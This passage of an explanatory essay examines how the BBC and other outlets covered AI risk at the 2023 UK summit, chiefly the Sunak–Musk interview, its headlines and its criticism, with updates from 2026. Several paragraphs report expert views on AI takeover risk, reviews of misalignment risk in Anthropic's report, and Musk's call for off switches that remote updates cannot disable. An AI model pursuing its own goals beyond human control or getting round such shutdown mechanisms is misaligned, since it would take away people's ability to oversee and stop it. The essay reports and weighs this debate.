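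To test this on the BBC, a researcher would have to compare the time it gave to each kind of risk before, during and after the summit. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is almost exactly what Innes had told the panel.

### The dispute in late 2026

Both the BBC preview and Kleinman contrasted existential risk with more immediate harms. By late 2026, some of the people most worried about existential risk thought it was immediate too. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and people could not stop them. He put the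 chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent. This figure is one expert's judgement, not a measurement. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so a critic could raise Andrew Ng's old suspicion that talk of danger suits the industry.

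METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a more cautious warning. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered February to July, had raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated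 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same week as the lectures, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

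Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a wide range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would be only one. They consider society's resilience the most neglected. Christiano thinks AI could take control within a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues think institutions will slow its effects and should be reformed in the meantime.

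## The Sunak–Musk conversation and how it could be reported

On the first day of the summit, Elon Musk told attendees that AI was an existential risk and "potentially the most pressing one", according to Heren's LBC article *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'* (2023). The next evening Rishi Sunak interviewed him on stage in London, and the BBC's headline was about the end of work. Musk had covered both subjects and several others, so the BBC could have led with something else, but it had much less control over the pictures and the questions.

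### Lancaster House and the terms of access

The event took place in the long gallery of Lancaster House, a grand venue in central London that had been a set for the TV drama *The Crown*. Stacey (2023) wrote in a Guardian sketch, *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*, that British officials had boasted for days about attracting the world's richest man. The audience was mostly invited business leaders.

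Most accounts put the length of the conversation at 40 minutes, though the Press Association put it at 50 and one Sky News report at close to an hour. A copy of the recording uploaded as a podcast, Metacast's *Latest* (2026), lasts 41 minutes.

Business leaders could ask questions, but the journalists attending could not, according to a Sky News report reposted by Newsio (2023). The New Statesman's writer, who watched from press seats in the back rows on one side, reported that Musk's platform, X, had exclusive broadcast rights. Television channels could use X's footage. The Irish News reported that nobody broadcast the event live or filmed it independently, and that X did not stream it later. The last point appears to be a mistake, because the Press Association story in LBC's *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (2023) says that X did stream it later, and Musk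 posted the video the same day.

None of these accounts names the camera crew. The restriction seems to have applied only to video, because newspapers printed stills by both a pool photographer and Downing Street's own photographer.

Under these terms a broadcaster such as the BBC could not choose the shots or film the audience's reactions, but it could choose which parts of the footage to show. A news clip on Dailymotion, just over three minutes long, includes the discussion of safety testing, regulation, jobs and content moderation on X, but leaves out China, robots and AI friends. It also cuts from Sunak's question about managing risks to Musk's remarks about dealing with regulators, omitting Musk's opening point that most software poses no danger to the public.

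Reporters could not press Musk on anything he said that evening, including new claims such as a "universal high income" for everyone, but they could compare his remarks with what he had said elsewhere. He told Sunak that he agreed with the vast majority of regulations. The New Statesman set this beside a post he had written less than a month earlier, complaining that civilisation was being "slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". Reporters had also questioned Musk outside the summit on Wednesday, so broadcasters had their own material about his general views. No second-hand account records how much of X's footage the BBC used, or whether it told its audience about the restrictions.

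### What Sunak and Musk said

Two long written versions of the conversation exist, and both have faults. Metacast's is a machine transcript full of misheard words. Skeptic, an American magazine, published a much cleaner version and described its edits as minor, but that version omits the discussion of robots and Sunak's main objection to a world without work. It also moves his answer to an audience member into the interview itself.

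Sunak began with a compliment from Bill Gates and asked why Musk had spent a decade urging caution. Musk called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra" and said that anyone who extrapolated the progress from the first GPT models to GPT-4 could see that AI would far surpass human intelligence. He thought AI would most likely be a force for good, but said the probability of its going bad was "not zero percent". He compared it to a magic genie, since stories about unlimited wishes usually end badly.

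Musk argued for regulation by saying that sports have referees and nobody proposes playing without one. He conceded that the rules would be "annoying" for developers. Sunak agreed that companies should not mark their own homework and said this was why Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute. But Musk also said that even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement, it would be "very powerful" for a government to have insight into AI and tell the public about its concerns. Sunak replied that he hoped to do better. At his press conference that afternoon, he had said that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" in the end, though he wanted evidence from testing first.

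Sunak said that inviting China had not been easy and asked whether the West could trust it. Musk called its presence "essential". He said the objection he heard most often to safety rules was that China would ignore them and take the lead, but that Chinese leaders had taken the subject seriously when he raised it with them earlier that year. This was a reason to talk to China, but it did not answer the question about trust. Sunak noted that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the same communiqué as everyone else, though China was not part of that day's agreement on testing.

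Sunak then said that jobs came up most when he talked to people about AI. He repeated his view from the press conference that AI was more of a "co-pilot" than a replacement for workers, and said it was already creating jobs. He cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he summarised as finding that about 60 per cent of jobs had not existed 40 years earlier. He said his task was to provide the education and retraining that would let people keep up.

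Musk politely disagreed. He said AI would become smarter than the smartest human, and then "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He gave no date, saying it was hard to tell exactly when this would happen. Sunak's statistic does not refute this prediction. Earlier technologies left people with work that machines could not do, but an AI that can do everything could also do the new jobs.

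Sunak replied, "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning," and asked where people would get their drive if a large part of their work disappeared. Musk joked that he sometimes wondered why he was working into the night when he could wait for AI to do it. He pointed out that people still enjoy racing each other although machines are faster, and that many jobs are dangerous or tedious. Sunak called "universal high income" "a nice phrase", but neither man discussed who would pay for it or own the AI.

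Sunak and Musk agreed about education. Sunak was most excited by the idea of a personal tutor for every child. Musk thought such tutors nearly existed, but later admitted that they first had to stop giving "confidently wrong" answers. Musk also expected people to make friends with AI systems that remembered every conversation, and said one of his sons, who has learning disabilities and finds it hard to make friends, would benefit. Sunak called this a surprising answer and said therapists already treated many patients online or by telephone.

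Robots came up only because a guest asked whether a country that fell behind in making them would be at a disadvantage. Musk thought Britain was well placed, but he worried about humanoid robots, which, unlike cars, can follow people up the stairs. Data Center Dynamics quoted him as proposing a "hardwired local cutoff that you can't update from the Internet". The reasoning was that anyone who can change a robot's software remotely could also disable an off switch that depended on it. "You're not selling this," Sunak told him, according to The Week. But Sunak added that participants in that day's summit session had made the same point about physical off switches.

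Another guest, the founder of an AI company in the north of England, said phishing attacks had already become more sophisticated and more common within about three months of ChatGPT's launch, and asked how to protect businesses and consumers. Musk said that openly available AI could already pass the tests websites use to tell people from bots, and suggested charging users of X a very small fee to make running large numbers of bots too expensive. Sunak described government research in which AI created fake profiles to infiltrate groups on social media. He said such profiles could soon dominate an argument about a local issue. This exchange came closer than any other that evening to the near-term risks that Zoe Kleinman had wanted people to worry about first.

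### The headlines

The table compares the headline of the BBC report by Kleinman and Sean Seddon with those of three other outlets. Time published Henshall's (2023) *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, Fortune published Taylor's (2023) *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'*, and The Irish Times published *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, which used copy from the Financial Times.

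| Outlet | Headline | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work" | Not known |
| Time (Henshall) | "Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs" | Sunak returns from the summit to interview Musk; they discuss risks, government action and jobs |
| Fortune (Taylor) | "Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'" | AI might wipe out humanity, or create a utopia without the need to work |
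| The Irish Times | "AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit" | Musk's prediction about jobs and his description of AI as the "most disruptive force in history" |

Time's headline is the most accurate of the paraphrases, because Musk said that the need for jobs would end. The BBC's "put an end to work" goes slightly further, since he expected some people to keep working by choice. The Irish Times' headline also describes him as addressing the summit, which had already closed. None of the four headlines mentions that he gave no date, though Kleinman and Seddon may have explained this in their article. Of the three known openings, only Fortune's mentions extinction.

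Other outlets led on different parts of the conversation. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023) led on Musk's remark about a referee. BreakingNews.ie led on humanoid robots, and LBC led on Sunak's wish for a culture in which people would give up a regular pay cheque to start a company and be "comfortable with failure". Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called Sunak out of touch for saying this during a cost-of-living crisis.

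The BBC's choice was therefore common, though others were available. It was also easy to justify, as Sunak had just said that people asked him about jobs more than anything else. However, a headline about jobs is not necessarily about a near-term risk. Musk's prediction depends on AI becoming more capable than any human, which is also the starting point for most warnings about existential risk. A reader could easily have missed the difference between that prediction and the risk of losing an office job in the next few years.

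### Criticism and defence

British journalists were mostly scathing about the interview. The Guardian compared Sunak to an "eager chatshow host", and Sam Coates of Sky News called the interview "one of the maddest events I've ever covered", as The Week reported. The New Statesman objected to the power Musk had gained by owning X, which had got him a seat among world leaders and then an interview with the prime minister "entirely on his terms".

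Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023), a repost of a Sky News analysis, identified questions that a journalist might have asked. Musk's satellite company, Starlink, could affect the war in Ukraine and provide internet access in Gaza, so his business decisions could conflict with British foreign policy. Sunak did not raise this. He did ask why X had replaced human moderators with notes written by its users, but he did not challenge Musk's favourable account.

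Ed Vaizey, a former culture minister and a peer from Sunak's own Conservative Party, called Musk's inclusion in the summit a "pathetic gimmick". Gray was milder in the Spectator article *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, calling the talk "essentially banal" because everybody had been having the same conversation all year.

Speaking to the BBC the day before, Sunak had defended the invitation by pointing to Musk's long record of warnings about AI. Musk had indeed been saying for nearly a decade that AI could threaten human survival, as Henshall noted, and that spring he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. But in July he launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, and The Irish Times reported critics' suspicion that he had wanted a pause so that he could catch up. Musk's record made him worth interviewing, but because he had a competing company, there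 was good reason to choose an independent interviewer who was willing to challenge him.

On 22 November, Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, asked what Sunak had hoped to learn from Musk. Sunak talked about the technology sector's importance to economic growth and said the rest of the world had seen Britain take a lead on regulating AI (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2023).

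Gill offered a more careful defence in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. He accepted that the interview might seem to "devalue the office of PM" and asked whether Downing Street had needed to give Musk so much control. But he judged that the summit had achieved its narrow aims. He wrote that its announcements, which included the testing agreement and an international advisory panel, would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier.

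These results are a defence of the summit more than of the interview, because governments had agreed them before Sunak and Musk sat down. Gill also thought Sunak would be happy with the coverage, citing prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cancer cures rather than "large scale human obsolescence", though he did not name any programmes. If he was right, television news that week was more positive than the headlines about the end of work.

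### Jobs in 2026

Musk has since given a timeframe for his prediction. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that Musk made the forecast at an investment forum in Washington.

Sunak has since moved some way towards Musk's view. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview with Elliott (2026), he said that earlier technologies had always created new jobs in the end, but that AI might spread so quickly that the losses came first. AI also affects many occupations at once, so people who lose their jobs may find that it has disrupted the alternatives too. He did not think this was certain, but he thought it was too plausible for a leader to "just assume the best", and he wished he had talked to the country more about it as prime minister. He suggested changing the tax system to favour labour. By then Sunak had advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft,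 which both sell AI.

The employment data are still inconclusive. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably explains at least part of the decline in youth hiring there.

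The American result is a warning for people starting their careers, and it fits Sunak's later worry better than his 2023 "co-pilot" view. Neither study can test Musk's prediction, which is about a time when AI can do every job.
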